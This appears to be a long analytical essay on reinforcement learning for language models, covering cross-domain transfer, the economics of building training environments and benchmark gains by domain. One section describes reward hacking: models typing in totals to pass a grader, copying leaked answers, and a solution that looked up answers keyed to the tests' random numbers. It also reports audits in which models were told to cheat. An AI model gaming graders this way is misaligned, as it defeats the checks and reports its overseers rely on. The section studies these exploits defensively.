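Pachocki attributes the rapid improvement from GPT-5.3 onward mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and he expects more major new abilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70. Mowshowitz questions whether lower perplexity caused the breakthroughs in mathematics, because many other things were improving at the same time. To settle this, OpenAI would have to give an old and a new base model the same RL and compare the results, as Shen and colleagues did in chess, but it hasn't published such a test.

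If the chess pattern holds at this scale, the stronger base models of 2026 should gain more from RL than GPT-4o did. But the gains may vary by domain. The chess models were pretrained on chess, and the mathematics models mostly on mathematics. A base model pretrained on millions of public software projects may improve quickly with RL on code but much more slowly with RL on insurance claims, where most of the relevant records are private.

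## Whether training in one domain improves others

How much RL can still improve frontier models depends largely on whether training in one domain improves performance in others. Without this transfer, a laboratory has to pay for training in every kind of work separately.

Suppose people want help in 100 domains, and a laboratory trains a model on 30 of them, which improves its score in each by 20 points. If its scores in the other 70 don't change, the average gain across all 100 is 6 points. If the other 70 improve by 5 points each, the average gain is 9.5 points. Training can also make a model worse at other things, which researchers call forgetting. If the other 70 lose 2 points each, the average gain is 4.6 points.

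Experiments on small open models have produced all three outcomes, sometimes with the same training data. But each experiment covered only a few domains, and the optimistic argument depends on training on many.

### The argument from breadth

Amodei expects RL to develop as pretraining did. He told Patel that GPT-1 learned from perhaps a billion words, mostly fiction, and that getting better at fiction did little to improve its predictions of other text. Generalisation began with GPT-2, which OpenAI trained on a much wider range of web pages. Amodei remembers giving a model a list of house sizes and prices and watching it continue the pattern, a rough linear regression that nobody had trained it to do.

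In this analogy, mathematics contests correspond to the fiction. Amodei expects generalisation to increase as RL spreads to more kinds of task. He said Anthropic builds environments for variety, rather than to teach each skill separately. He also said models already generalise substantially from tasks with checkable answers to tasks without them. His remaining doubt is that this transfer might stay incomplete for work such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel.

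Patel asked why companies put so much effort into teaching models to use particular programs, such as Slack, if training in one domain improves others. In a later Dwarkesh Podcast essay on learning on the job, he pointed out that computer use has improved slowly even though its results are easy to check. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, Mowshowitz mostly sides with Amodei but adds that models tend to do less well on tasks unlike those they were trained on.

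The analogy is imperfect because GPT-2 also had more than ten times as many parameters as GPT-1, so the breadth of the training data wasn't the only change. Varied web text was also almost free, while somebody has to build each RL environment. If RL needs anything like that much variety before it generalises, a laboratory could run out of money first.

Researchers outside the largest laboratories were also fairly hopeful in September 2026. Millidge told Patel that a lasting gap between training environments and real work was possible but unlikely. John Schulman, chief scientist at Thinking Machines and a co-founder of OpenAI, agreed that such a gap could hold AI back. In his experience, each new model catches up with people in some areas and impresses everyone, but starts to feel dumb after a month or so, as users notice its poor judgement or its failure to check its own work. That pattern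 would fit gains that spread widely but unevenly.

### Training on one domain at a time

Hu et al. looked for transfer in 18 open models whose developers had disclosed their RL data. They tested each model and the one it started from on 16 benchmarks in mathematics, code and "knowledge-intensive reasoning", which includes medicine, law and finance. On average, the models gained 2.87 points in the domains they had trained on and lost 3.19 points elsewhere.

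Results varied widely among the 18 models. Twelve got worse outside their training domains and six got better. Without the three largest losses, all above 20 points, the average change would be a small gain, and without the largest gain as well, it would be about zero. One coding model with 7 billion parameters gained 30 points on code and lost 23 in other domains, while the 14-billion-parameter version gained 25 on code and 24 in other domains. Eight of the models also got worse in the domains they were trained on, so some of the training recipes were probably poor.

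Some of the losses may have little to do with reasoning. A finance model fell from 3.3% to 1.3% on PubMedQA, a set of medical questions answered yes, no or maybe. Guessing would score far higher than either model did, so they were probably answering in a form that the grader didn't accept.

To remove differences in training recipe, Hu et al. trained three copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, each on 40,000 problems from one domain. None of the copies improved significantly overall outside its own domain. The mathematics copy gained 3.1 points on mathematics and lost 1.8 elsewhere. But a 3-billion-parameter Llama model given the same mathematics training gained 6.5 points on mathematics and 1.4 elsewhere, so whether scores outside mathematics rose or fell depended on the starting model.

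Training on mathematics helped with code more than training on code helped with mathematics, and neither helped with knowledge-intensive tasks. Hu et al. attribute this pattern to the strict step-by-step structure that mathematics and code share. The copy trained on knowledge-intensive problems improved at mathematics, which they take as a sign that looser reasoning includes the stricter kind. But that copy also got worse at its own domain, so this is weak evidence.

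In the mathematics run, the gap between gains in mathematics and gains in other domains widened during training, then leveled off after one full pass through the data. If larger models behave the same way, a laboratory can't improve neglected domains just by training more on the ones it already covers.

### Training on five domains together

Laboratories rarely train on one domain alone. Some, including DeepSeek with R1, mix the domains in one run. Others train a specialist model for each domain and then merge them. *To Mix or To Merge* (2026) compares these approaches on Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter model. The researchers first did supervised finetuning on 14 million examples, then trained five specialists for 400 steps each and one mixed model for 1,000 steps.

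| Benchmark | Before RL | Specialist in this domain | Best specialist from another domain | Mixed run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 56.0 | 77.7 | 67.8 (instruction following) | 81.2 |
| LiveCodeBench v5 (coding) | 55.9 | 65.0 | 63.0 (agent) | 63.2 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 42.7 | 53.8 | 58.5 (mathematics) | 53.6 |
| IFBench (instruction following) | 38.4 | 59.5 | 40.8 (agent) | 61.2 |
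| BFCL v3 (agent) | 50.1 | 59.1 | 50.6 (coding) | 60.7 |

Training in other domains improved performance in mathematics, coding and science a good deal. The mathematics specialist even beat the science specialist on science questions, perhaps because these questions require more calculation than scientific knowledge. But on instruction following and on the agent tasks, which require the model to call tools over several turns, no other specialist came close to the one trained in that domain. The researchers explain the result on agent tasks by noting that rollouts in the other four domains contain no tool calls, so the model never practises them.

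The mixed run scored 1.6 points higher than the agent specialist on agent tasks, with much less agent training. Agent tasks made up about 12% of the mixed data, so if the run sampled in proportion, it spent the equivalent of about 117 steps on them, compared with the specialist's 400. This suggests that reasoning skills from other domains can help with tool use once the model has had some practice with tools, although the difference in scores was small. Merging the agent specialist with the mathematics or coding specialist also improved agent scores.

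The best merging method, which trained a new model to imitate all five specialists, averaged 61.6 across nine benchmarks. The mixed run averaged 61.2 with only 58.3% as many GPU-hours. When compute was roughly equal, with 200 steps for each specialist, the mixed run averaged 4.15 points higher. The domains interfered with each other very little, but mixing them made the model considerably worse at verifying the steps of its own reasoning, one of the weaknesses Schulman sees in current models.

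This is encouraging for a laboratory that wants to add domains, because adding one needn't reduce performance in the others by much. But it doesn't test Amodei's prediction. The researchers trained the mixed model on all five domains they tested it on, so its scores don't show how well it would do in a sixth.

### The same training data, opposite effects

In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng and colleagues trained two models of similar size, Qwen3-14B-Base and Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT, on the same 48,000 mathematics problems for 200 steps.

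| Benchmark | Qwen before and after | Gemma before and after |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 14.3 → 33.1 | 25.9 → 28.4 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 54.3 → 66.1 | 69.3 → 65.0 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 42.4 → 47.3 | 38.1 → 35.9 |
| MC-TACO (common sense about time) | 50.0 → 63.5 | 76.5 → 68.1 |
| ToolUse | 30.9 → 22.7 | 43.3 → 52.6 |
| IFEval (instruction following) | 66.2 → 59.6 | 69.3 → 68.1 |
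| CoQA (questions about a passage) | 11.8 → 53.6 | 52.3 → 78.6 |

On 8 of the 14 benchmarks outside mathematics, one of the two models, Qwen and Gemma, improved while the other got worse. Both got worse at following instructions and on two safety tests. Their large gains on CoQA probably came largely from learning the expected answer format. Excluding CoQA, Qwen gained an average of 0.5 points outside mathematics and Gemma lost 1.1, so the gains and losses nearly cancelled out.

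Google had already trained Gemma to follow instructions, while Qwen was a base model that still had more to learn about following them. Perhaps any post-training would have produced some of Qwen's gains.

Cheng and colleagues also trained both models to imitate worked solutions from a larger Qwen model. Imitation raised Qwen's AIME 2024 score to 63.0, far above the RL result, but lowered its ToolUse score from 30.9 to 4.1. Gemma got worse on every benchmark outside mathematics. O'Neill described a similar trade-off in the discussion that 张 reported. In that account, models lose general abilities after hundreds of small imitation updates. RL changes the weights much less, so it preserves more of those abilities but adds little new knowledge. Some of the difference in Cheng and colleagues' experiment may come from the learning rate, which was 50 times higher for imitation.

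### How training changes the choice of strategy

Cheng and colleagues explain these mixed effects by dividing a rollout into two parts. The model first chooses a strategy, such as algebra or trying every case, and then carries it out. RL makes the strategies that succeed on the training problems more likely, and this preference spreads to other problems that the model represents in a similar way. With one training problem, their result for a strategy s on a new problem is:

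P_after(s, new) ∝ P_before(s, new) × [P_after(s, training) / P_before(s, training)]^c

Each P is the probability that the model chooses s on the new or the training problem. The exponent c measures how much the model's internal representations of the two problems overlap. When c is 0, training does not change the probabilities on the new problem. When there are many training problems, each contributes one such factor.

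Suppose RL raises the probability of choosing algebra on the training problem from 30% to 90%, so the other strategies' combined probability falls from 70% to 10%. On the new problem, the model initially chooses algebra 20% of the time. If c is 0.5, algebra's probability is multiplied by √3 and the others' by √(1/7), and after rescaling the model chooses algebra 53% of the time. This is a large improvement if only algebra works on the new problem, but if only the other strategies work, the model's chance of choosing a suitable one drops from 80% to 47%.

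So the same preference can produce transfer on one task and forgetting on another. The same data can also affect two models differently, depending on their preferences before training. In this theory, if training continues to its limit, a model keeps only the strategies with the most support from the training problems and can no longer solve tasks that need any other strategy.

To see whether real models behave this way, Cheng and colleagues had another language model label the strategies in Qwen's answers to 240 questions, with 16 answers per question before RL and 16 after. The average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, but 12.7% of the answers after RL used a strategy that hadn't appeared in any of the 16 earlier answers. In one coding problem, all 16 earlier answers compared every pair of positions, while 11 of the later ones used binary search, which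 is much faster.

Those strategies may not have been new to the model, since 16 answers can easily miss a strategy it rarely uses. The formula also assumes that the model's list of strategies and its internal representations stay fixed, which isn't exactly true of a real model. Cheng and colleagues analysed only Qwen's answers, so they haven't shown that a different choice of strategies is why Gemma so often moved the other way.

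Schulman has noticed a similar narrowing in creative writing, where RL-trained models reuse the same themes and character names. Benchmarks with one correct answer per question can't measure this loss of variety.

### Solving more problems in many attempts

The same mechanism can also change how many problems a model solves when it gets many attempts at each. Cheng and colleagues gave Qwen 1,024 attempts at each problem before RL, after RL on mathematics, and after RL on mathematics plus 5,000 coding problems.

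| Benchmark | Pass@1024 before RL | After mathematics | After mathematics and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 90.0% | 83.3% | 86.7% |
| AIME 2025 | 76.7% | 83.3% | 90.0% |
| CodeContests | 63.1% | 63.7% | 60.5% |
| GPQA Diamond | 100.0% | 97.5% | 98.5% |
| BoxNet | 34.0% | 51.0% | 67.0% |

Most of these changes are small. Each AIME has 30 problems, so the drop from 90.0% to 83.3% is two problems. GPQA Diamond is multiple choice, so a model that gets 1,024 guesses at a question is almost certain to pick the right answer at least once.

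BoxNet, a puzzle from the Reasoning Gym collection, is an exception to the pattern Yue and colleagues found, in which base models catch up with RL-trained ones when both have many attempts. Although Qwen didn't train on BoxNet, RL on mathematics raised its pass@1 from 3.8% to 9.9% and its pass@1024 from 34% to 51%. Gemma's pass@1024 also rose, from 16% to 30%, but its pass@1 fell.

RL could have widened the range of solved puzzles without teaching any new strategies. If training raises the chance of success on a puzzle from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, pass@1 barely changes, but the chance of at least one success in 1,024 attempts rises from about 10% to 64%. This effect can be largest on tasks where the base model rarely succeeds. In familiar domains, the base model already solves most problems at least occasionally, and RL can just as easily suppress a rare strategy that is necessary for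 some of those problems.

Of these experiments, the run with added code comes closest to testing breadth. On the 11 benchmarks outside both mathematics and coding, it beat the mathematics-only run on eight and scored 2.7 points higher on average. It also did better on BoxNet. These results fit Amodei's argument, but they compare only two runs. The run with added code also improved much more on mathematics, scoring 46.2 on AIME 2024 compared with 33.1 for the mathematics-only run, so its other gains may reflect a more successful run overall rather than the benefit of breadth.

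### Predicting transfer in a longer run

To test their fitted curves, Cheng and colleagues extended these Qwen runs from 200 to 350 steps, nearly doubling the compute. The mathematics run stayed closer to the log-linear forecast, while the run with added code curved towards a plateau.

The mixed run flattened first, but this doesn't mean that a broader mixture is worse. Its fitted ceiling on AIME 2024 was 47%, compared with 36% for the mathematics run. It may have flattened first because it had already learned more of what could be learned from its problems. With less than twice the compute, the mathematics run could still have levelled off later.

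The forecasts were good for mathematics but much less reliable for coding and planning. When the model trained on mathematics was tested on LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark, the fitted sigmoid had a ceiling of 100% and a halfway point far beyond the compute used, so it gave no useful estimate of the limit. A laboratory may therefore be able to predict how more RL will improve the domain it trains on but have little idea how the same run will affect other domains.

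### From small models to frontier models

These experiments mostly study the stage at which Amodei would expect weak transfer, so they don't refute his argument. A model that has trained on one domain, or even five, resembles GPT-1 more than GPT-2. To test his argument directly, researchers would have to train similar models on, say, 5, 50 and 500 kinds of environment, using the same total compute for each model, and compare them on domains none of them had trained on.

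Frontier models may also have broad reasoning skills before RL begins, which could leave RL with less to transfer. Millidge estimates that mid-training on large amounts of synthetic reasoning already takes a model about 80% of the way to its final RL version. Frontier laboratories can also limit forgetting by including instruction following, safety and tool use in the training mixture, so their customers would probably notice smaller losses than those caused by training only on mathematics.

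Size alone may not improve transfer. In Hu et al.'s comparisons within model families, gains inside the training domain grew more with size than gains outside it, but the family of coding models described above followed no steady trend. The models compared had at most 32 billion parameters, so applying these results to the largest commercial models would be a long extrapolation.

OpenAI has shown that behaviour, as opposed to skill, can transfer broadly across domains. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models* reports that the company added a small share of realistic conversations to its usual RL and rewarded traits such as truthfulness and admitting uncertainty. The model improved on 44 of 53 benchmarks, which covered areas such as honesty, reward hacking and handling health questions. Training on health conversations alone improved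 results in other areas, and health results improved even when the training left out health and science data.

A habit such as admitting uncertainty is useful in any subject, so it makes sense that it carries over to other domains. But knowing which documents an insurer needs to settle a claim is useful mostly in insurance. Many jobs require both general habits and domain-specific knowledge, and RL in other domains is much more likely to teach the habits.

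The agent result from *To Mix or To Merge* is probably the most useful for a laboratory deciding what to build next. Training in other domains didn't improve tool use until the model had been trained with tools, but then a modest share of agent tasks was enough to match a specialist model. If frontier models behave the same way, a laboratory will still need environments for each new kind of work, but may need fewer tasks in each than if it trained on that work alone.

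## What it takes to build training environments for a new domain

Skills learned in one kind of work don't reliably carry over to another, so a laboratory that wants a model to use spreadsheets well usually has to build or buy spreadsheet tasks. In early 2026 a task typically cost $200 to $2,000, and by July laboratories were paying more than $5,000 for a decent coding task. Much of this money goes to skilled people who make tasks hard enough to improve a strong model and write graders that the model can't exploit.

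The fullest public account of this work is the one Barber and Denain wrote for Epoch AI. In early 2026, they questioned 18 people at startups that build training environments and at large and small labs.

### Making a spreadsheet environment

One example is a clone of Excel. A developer writes a program that behaves like the real spreadsheet and lets the model take actions such as clicking on cells or typing formulas. Each rollout needs its own copy, starting from the same workbook, so that rewards within a group are comparable. Running many copies at once is hard. In *RL Systems Mind the Gap*, Chen, Cheang and Patel (2026) report that when they tried to run 960 coding rollouts at once, they exceeded their account limits with a supplier, and some copies took an hour to start.

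A buggy clone of a website can be worse for training than no clone. If sorting a column in the clone sometimes deletes rows, for example, the model being trained learns to avoid sorting. One lab researcher complained to Barber and Denain that many people have an AI model write buggy clones that are useless for training.

A single clone can support hundreds of tasks, each with its own prompt, starting workbook and grader. One task might ask for a pivot table (a summary of a long list of records) showing revenue by region. Task writers need to know both the work and where current models fail. *The Future of Meta Superintelligence* (Kan, Martin-Prin and colleagues, 2026) reports that a finance analyst who has to invent a hard enough task often produces a contrived one, with a prompt far more detailed than anyone would really write. Much of the difficulty in real work is finding the relevant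 emails and files, and a prompt that supplies everything removes that difficulty.

Suppliers therefore want screen recordings of people doing their ordinary jobs. A recording provides a realistic task and shows what state the software should end in. With thousands of recordings of roughly the same task, a language model can draft most of a grading rubric, although a person still has to review it and weight each criterion. Meta has started recording its own employees' screens, keyboards and mouse movements for this purpose.

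A grader can check a pivot table by comparing it with a reference solution. A slide deck has no single right answer, so a supplier may hire consultants and designers to write a rubric, as ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier* describes.

The developer then has the model attempt each task many times to see how hard it is. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted a pass rate of at least 2% to 3%, or one success in 64 or 128 rollouts. At a 2% pass rate, a group of 8 rollouts has only a 15% chance of containing a success, while a group of 64 has a 73% chance. If the model never passes, the task may be impossible, unless a person has solved it without seeing the answer. A laboratory might drop a task once the model passes it about 70% of the time.

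Getting the difficulty wrong wastes a lot of compute. In one of Chen and colleagues' runs, an average of 55% of the problems taught the model nothing because it solved them on every attempt. Partly as a result, the chips that update the model spent 74% of the time waiting for useful rollouts.

A laboratory can reuse the clone with later models, but many of the old tasks will be too easy for them. ChinaTalk reports that environments lose value as models improve, which gives suppliers a reason to sell each environment quickly to as many customers as they can.

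Training environments are easier to build for coding than for most domains because programmers have already published problems, solutions and tests together. Kourabi and Patel describe how the developers of SWE-rebench, a public collection of tasks, started from 450,000 proposed code changes on GitHub. They kept a change only if at least one test failed before it, all the failing tests passed after it, and it broke nothing that had worked. After these and other filters, 21,336 tasks remained, fewer than 5% of the original changes. Developers can also create an almost unlimited number of tasks by putting new bugs into working code. Insurance companies, by contrast, have no public archive of claims labelled with the correct decisions.

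### Checking for reward hacking

If the pivot-table grader checks only the final numbers, a model could add up the revenue some other way, type the totals into the cells, and get full reward without making a pivot table. RL would then make it more likely to do this again. In coding environments, models have found answers online or in later versions of the project that the developer forgot to remove.

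Barber and Denain's interviewees consistently named resistance to reward hacking as the most important sign of an environment's quality, even though models had become less prone to it over the previous year. One founder said checking an environment takes "many many iterations".

A grader that is good enough for one model may not be good enough for a stronger one, because stronger models find more flaws in graders. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) asked Claude models to write code changes that would pass the tests on 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified without fixing the bug. Rajan counted a success only if the change behaved differently from the correct fix when both were run. Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded on 22% of tasks, and the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 on 58%. Many of the differences were in unusual cases, and Sonnet 5.5's change differed on a case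 described in the bug report in only 22% of tasks.

*Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) reports a larger audit, of 1,860 tasks that models carry out by typing commands. Three frontier models, again told to cheat, managed to do so on 22% of the tasks, and on 53% of those in the widely used Terminal-Bench 2.0.

Models cheat less when they aren't asked to cheat. Rajan also examined 873 solutions that had passed their tests and then become training examples for a coding model. AI reviewers judged 6.9% of them wrong. One of these checked for the random numbers that the tests used and looked up the answers in a prepared table. Even a few percent could be a problem, because RL would reinforce such solutions.

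Repairing flawed tasks is quick, but some flaws remain. Rajan notes that the maintainers of another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, repaired or removed 480 of its 731 tasks in 404 engineer-hours, or about 50 minutes per task. He then sampled 100 tasks from the repaired version and found that 23 could still be hacked with a single round of attacks. Language models can write additional tests, but 62% of the tests they wrote in one of his experiments rejected the correct fix. In coding, a developer can catch such mistakes automatically by running every new test on both the correct fix and the wrong one. Using this check, Rajan obtained working tests for 290 of 324 wrong fixes in one training set.

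Nobody can check a slide deck or a medical answer against a correct version in this way. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared AI graders with a panel of stronger ones. The better grader agreed with the panel 92% of the time, and training did not make the model noticeably better at exploiting that grader's mistakes. The panel still rejected 15% to 21% of the new credit the grader gave medical answers during training, and 19% to 28% for science answers. Environments for subjective work can therefore be useful, but they need strong graders, which use more compute, and their rewards still contain many errors.

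### Prices and suppliers

The price of an environment depends mainly on how faithful and how difficult it has to be.

| Item | Price | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clone of a website | About $20,000 | January 2026 | Kourabi and Patel |
| High-quality clone of a complex product such as Slack | About $300,000 | Early 2026 | Barber and Denain |
| One task | Usually $200 to $2,000, rarely $20,000 | Early 2026 | Barber and Denain |
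| One decent coding task | More than $5,000 | July 2026 | Kan and colleagues |

Exclusive rights to a training environment cost about four to five times as much as non-exclusive ones. Laboratories pay this to keep their training methods private. ChinaTalk reports that Chinese laboratories try to buy products that OpenAI and Anthropic have already found useful. It estimates that American suppliers sell Chinese laboratories about $500 million worth of data, including environments.

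Labour explains much of the price of coding tasks. Kan and colleagues report that Mechanize, which builds software environments, pays its engineers more than $400,000 a year and expects about one good task a week from each. That is about $8,000 in salary per task. Barber and Denain's interviewees said finding experts was easier than managing them. Managers have to make sure contractors check their work and don't simply have a language model do it.

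The market for training environments grew quickly. In September 2025, The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on them over the following year. By January 2026, Kourabi and Patel had counted more than 35 companies selling environments, most with fewer than 20 employees. OpenAI had bought hundreds of cloned websites, and Anthropic was working with more than a dozen suppliers.

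In a SemiAnalysis discussion recorded in July 2026, analysts estimated that the leading laboratories' combined budgets for environment data that year were well over $10 billion, and that the best coding tasks cost more than $10,000 (Chinese transcript in 许, *SemiAnalysis最新对谈*). This is an outside estimate, but suppliers' revenues are also large. Mercor, which hires professionals to write and grade tasks, took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025. About 91% came from companies that build foundation models (茄子, 2026, *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*). Some of that revenue comes from evaluating models rather than from environments. In November, investors valued Mercor at $20 billion, twice its valuation a year earlier (CNA, 2026, *AI training startup Mercor valued at $20 billion in latest funding round*).

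AI labs also build environments themselves. In May 2026, Meta assigned about 3,000 engineers to this work full-time. At Mechanize's pace, they would produce about 150,000 tasks a year.

### How much a task is worth

How much a laboratory will pay for a task depends partly on how much compute it will use to train on that task. Mechanize's founders made this argument in August 2025 in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* (Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu, 2025) and predicted that laboratories would be paying a few thousand dollars per task within about a year. They expected an average rollout to reach 500,000 tokens by then, which would cost $7.50 at xAI's price of $15 per million tokens for Grok 4.

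In a post for Redwood Research, Ryan Greenblatt estimated that a long rollout costs only $0.10 to $1. He agreed that labs could reasonably spend about as much on an environment as on the compute to train on it, but thought Mechanize had overstated next year's average spending by perhaps ten times or more. The table applies both estimates to Mechanize's assumption of five uses with 64 rollouts each, or 320 in total.

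| | Greenblatt, low | Greenblatt, high | Mechanize |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rollout | $0.10 | $1 | $7.50 |
| One use (64 rollouts) | $6.40 | $64 | $480 |
| Five uses | $32 | $320 | $2,400 |

Suppose a laboratory can buy tasks for $100 each, half of which are useless, or tasks for $1,000 each that always work. It spends the same compute on every task and finds out only afterwards which ones were useless.

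| Compute per task | Cost per useful task, buying at $100 | Cost per useful task, buying at $1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| $32 | $264 | $1,032 |
| $320 | $840 | $1,320 |
| $2,400 | $5,000 | $3,400 |

Expensive tasks are the better buy once compute exceeds $800 per task, because useless tasks then waste more in compute than the laboratory saved on the purchase. Below that, cheap tasks are the better buy despite the waste. The laboratory can discard many useless tasks after a few trial rollouts, which raises the break-even point. However, trial rollouts may not reveal that the model can hack a task, and training on such a task does harm as well as wasting compute.

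The same reasoning applies to cloned software. If a clone has 300 tasks, its lifetime compute costs $720,000 by Mechanize's estimate and $9,600 to $96,000 by Greenblatt's. Spending $300,000 to clone Slack therefore looks sensible on Mechanize's estimate but extravagant on Greenblatt's.

Much of the disagreement is about what a token costs a lab. Mechanize used the selling price, reasoning that xAI could have sold the same computing time to customers. Analysts in the SemiAnalysis discussion put Anthropic's margin on such sales at 85% or more. At that margin, tokens that sell for $7.50 cost at most about $1.13 to produce, and 320 rollouts cost about $360, close to Greenblatt's upper figure. The selling price is the better guide when customers are waiting for the chips, and the production cost when the chips would otherwise sit idle.

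The other inputs vary by task. A commenter on Greenblatt's post, jsd, pointed out that hard software tasks often take millions of tokens, which would raise the cost of a rollout well above $7.50. But Chen and colleagues write that groups usually contain 8 or 16 rollouts, with 64 for especially hard work such as writing code for graphics chips. With 16 rollouts, Mechanize's figure of $2,400 would fall to $600.

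By July 2026, laboratories were paying as much for good coding tasks as Mechanize had predicted, although Mechanize sells such tasks and so had an interest in the prediction. Greenblatt may well have been right too, since his objection was about the average environment. Kourabi and Patel report that DeepSeek trained its V3.2 model on 24,667 coding tasks extracted from GitHub. At $5,000 each, those tasks would have cost $123 million, far more than an automated process would cost.

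### Environments written by models

Models can now do much of this work. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (September 2026) describes a process in which one AI agent checks whether a software project can be run and tested automatically, then designs a task from it. Another agent sets up the files and tests and removes anything that would give away the answer. Several agents attempt the task, and an inspector checks their attempts for errors and possible hacks. If it finds any, a repair agent fixes them and the task goes back for another inspection. DeepSeek also trains the model to write better tasks by rewarding it for ones that are difficult and correct.

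DeepSeek made no major changes to its training algorithm for this release and attributes essentially all of its post-training gains to better data and environments. This is the developer's own assessment, but it suggests that better environments were still improving models in late 2026.

Environments can be very cheap to generate. *Envs-FORGE* (2026) compares four methods in which a model turns existing command-line tasks into new ones at the right difficulty. Each method produced 100 verified environments with fewer than 3 million tokens. Even at $15 per million tokens, that is less than 50 cents per environment. *EnvFactory* (2026) describes a fully automated system that built 85 environments in seven domains. Training on them improved Qwen3 models by up to 15% on a test of tool use.

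In 2025, Greenblatt doubted that models would soon build high-quality environments mostly by themselves, and guessed that it might take about three years. The DeepSeek process is impressive progress towards that, but it starts from real software projects and records of work by employees and partners. DeepSeek calls its model's ability to construct tasks "far from perfect". The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) also describes agents taking shortcuts in verification when building environments, and the use of another agent to remove faulty tasks.

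Automation reduces the cost of building the thousandth task in a domain much more than the cost of building the first. For insurance claims, for example, a lab still needs access to real claims, people who know how to settle them, and a grader those people trust.

### Spending and coverage

A laboratory has to keep buying tasks even in a domain it covers well, because the old ones become too easy for its model, so budgets of this size don't prove that laboratories have covered most kinds of work. Coding has more environments than almost any other domain, and its prices have risen most visibly. Kan and colleagues describe Anthropic as the most aggressive buyer of coding data. A large part of the total may therefore be spent on staying ahead in coding.

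The mix of domains is more informative than the total. Some of Barber and Denain's interviewees thought demand for mathematics tasks might be shrinking. Others expected demand for office tasks, such as filing expense reports, updating customer records and making slides, to grow fast, and one founder predicted that it would "explode" in 2026. Kourabi and Patel reported that Anthropic was expanding into computer use and biology, and that spending on music, photography and design was increasing. This new buying suggests that laboratories had not already covered these areas.

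Scale AI's statement that RL made up more than half of its training work by February 2026 can't settle the question either. Scale is a vendor describing its own orders, and Kourabi and Patel report that several laboratories had mostly stopped using it after Meta invested in it. The executive who gave Kantrowitz the figure also said that RL generalises only to a limited extent, which is a reason to expect more orders for new domains.

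A lack of good tasks, and of people who can make them, limits the supply of training environments more than money does. Laboratories could afford to buy far more environments. Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 was nearly $10 billion, roughly SemiAnalysis's minimum estimate of all the leading laboratories' combined environment budgets for the whole year.

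The evidence on spending suggests that many kinds of work still need more training tasks, and it shows why providing them will be slow. Suppose a laboratory spends $1 billion a year on tasks at $2,000 each, and half of them are for coding. That leaves 250,000 tasks for other work, or 500 for each of 500 kinds. Five hundred tasks might be enough to make a model useful in a new job if skills transfer well once it has had some practice. Otherwise, the laboratory will need many more, and it will have to replace the easy ones each time the model improves.

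## Which domains have improved and which have lagged

By late 2026, scores had risen by large amounts in mathematics, unfamiliar games, office documents and freelance projects, while legal and medical scores had moved much less. The gains are evidence against the view that RL has stopped helping everywhere, since scores would then have flattened across most kinds of work. A domain can lag because laboratories have hardly trained on it, because they have trained on it heavily and gained little, or for another reason, such as weak pretraining data. Of these, only heavy training with little gain supports the view that RL is reaching saturation.

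The table gives the longest available comparison for each kind of work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the latest mathematics and freelance results, and QbitAI reported the exact mathematics scores. The papers that introduced the freelance and games tests give the earlier scores in those rows. Understanding AI compares the office results, and the computer-use scores are from Digitalic's *GPT-5.4 supera l’uomo nei task desktop* and R&D World (2026).

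| Work and test | Earlier result | Latest result | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, FrontierMath Tier 4 | About 5%, July 2025 | 97.6%, GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Later score is on a revised problem set |
| Unfamiliar games, ARC-AGI-3 | Under 1%, March 2026 | 79%, Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026 | Standard set-up |
| Freelance projects, Remote Labor Index | 2.5%, October 2025 | 41.3%, Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026 | Share at least as good as a professional's work |
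| Office documents, GDPval | 47.6%, Claude Opus 4.1, autumn 2025 | Over 85%, November 2026 | Each task supplies the source documents |
| Computer use, OSWorld-Verified | 47.3%, GPT-5.2, December 2025 | 85.0%, Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | Many short tasks; people score 72.4% |
| Coding, FrontierCode 2.0 | None, as the test dates from October 2026 | 49.1%, Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026 | Share of changes good enough to merge |

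The same model can score very differently on a test depending on the software it runs in. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that Fable 5.2 scores 79% on ARC-AGI-3 in the standard set-up and 97.7% in its developer's own software.

Coding has no long record on a single hard test, because tests stop being hard as models improve. Fable 5, for example, scored 95% on SWE-bench Verified in June. *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) puts GPT-6 Astra at 42.8% on FrontierCode 2.0, about six points behind Fable 5.2. Scores rose faster on an earlier version of the test, from 13.4% for Opus 4.8 to 29.3% for Fable 5, according to Anthropic figures that CodingFleet reproduces.

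### A full benchmark and an exhausted method

GPT-6 Astra can gain only about 2 more points on FrontierMath Tier 4, so the test can no longer measure progress. Training may still be improving the model's mathematics. Anthropic, for example, measures how much of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem a team of agents can translate into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Mowshowitz reports that Fable 5.2 raised this score from 21% to 35%, and that a team of 1,000 agents then translated the whole proof in 30 hours.

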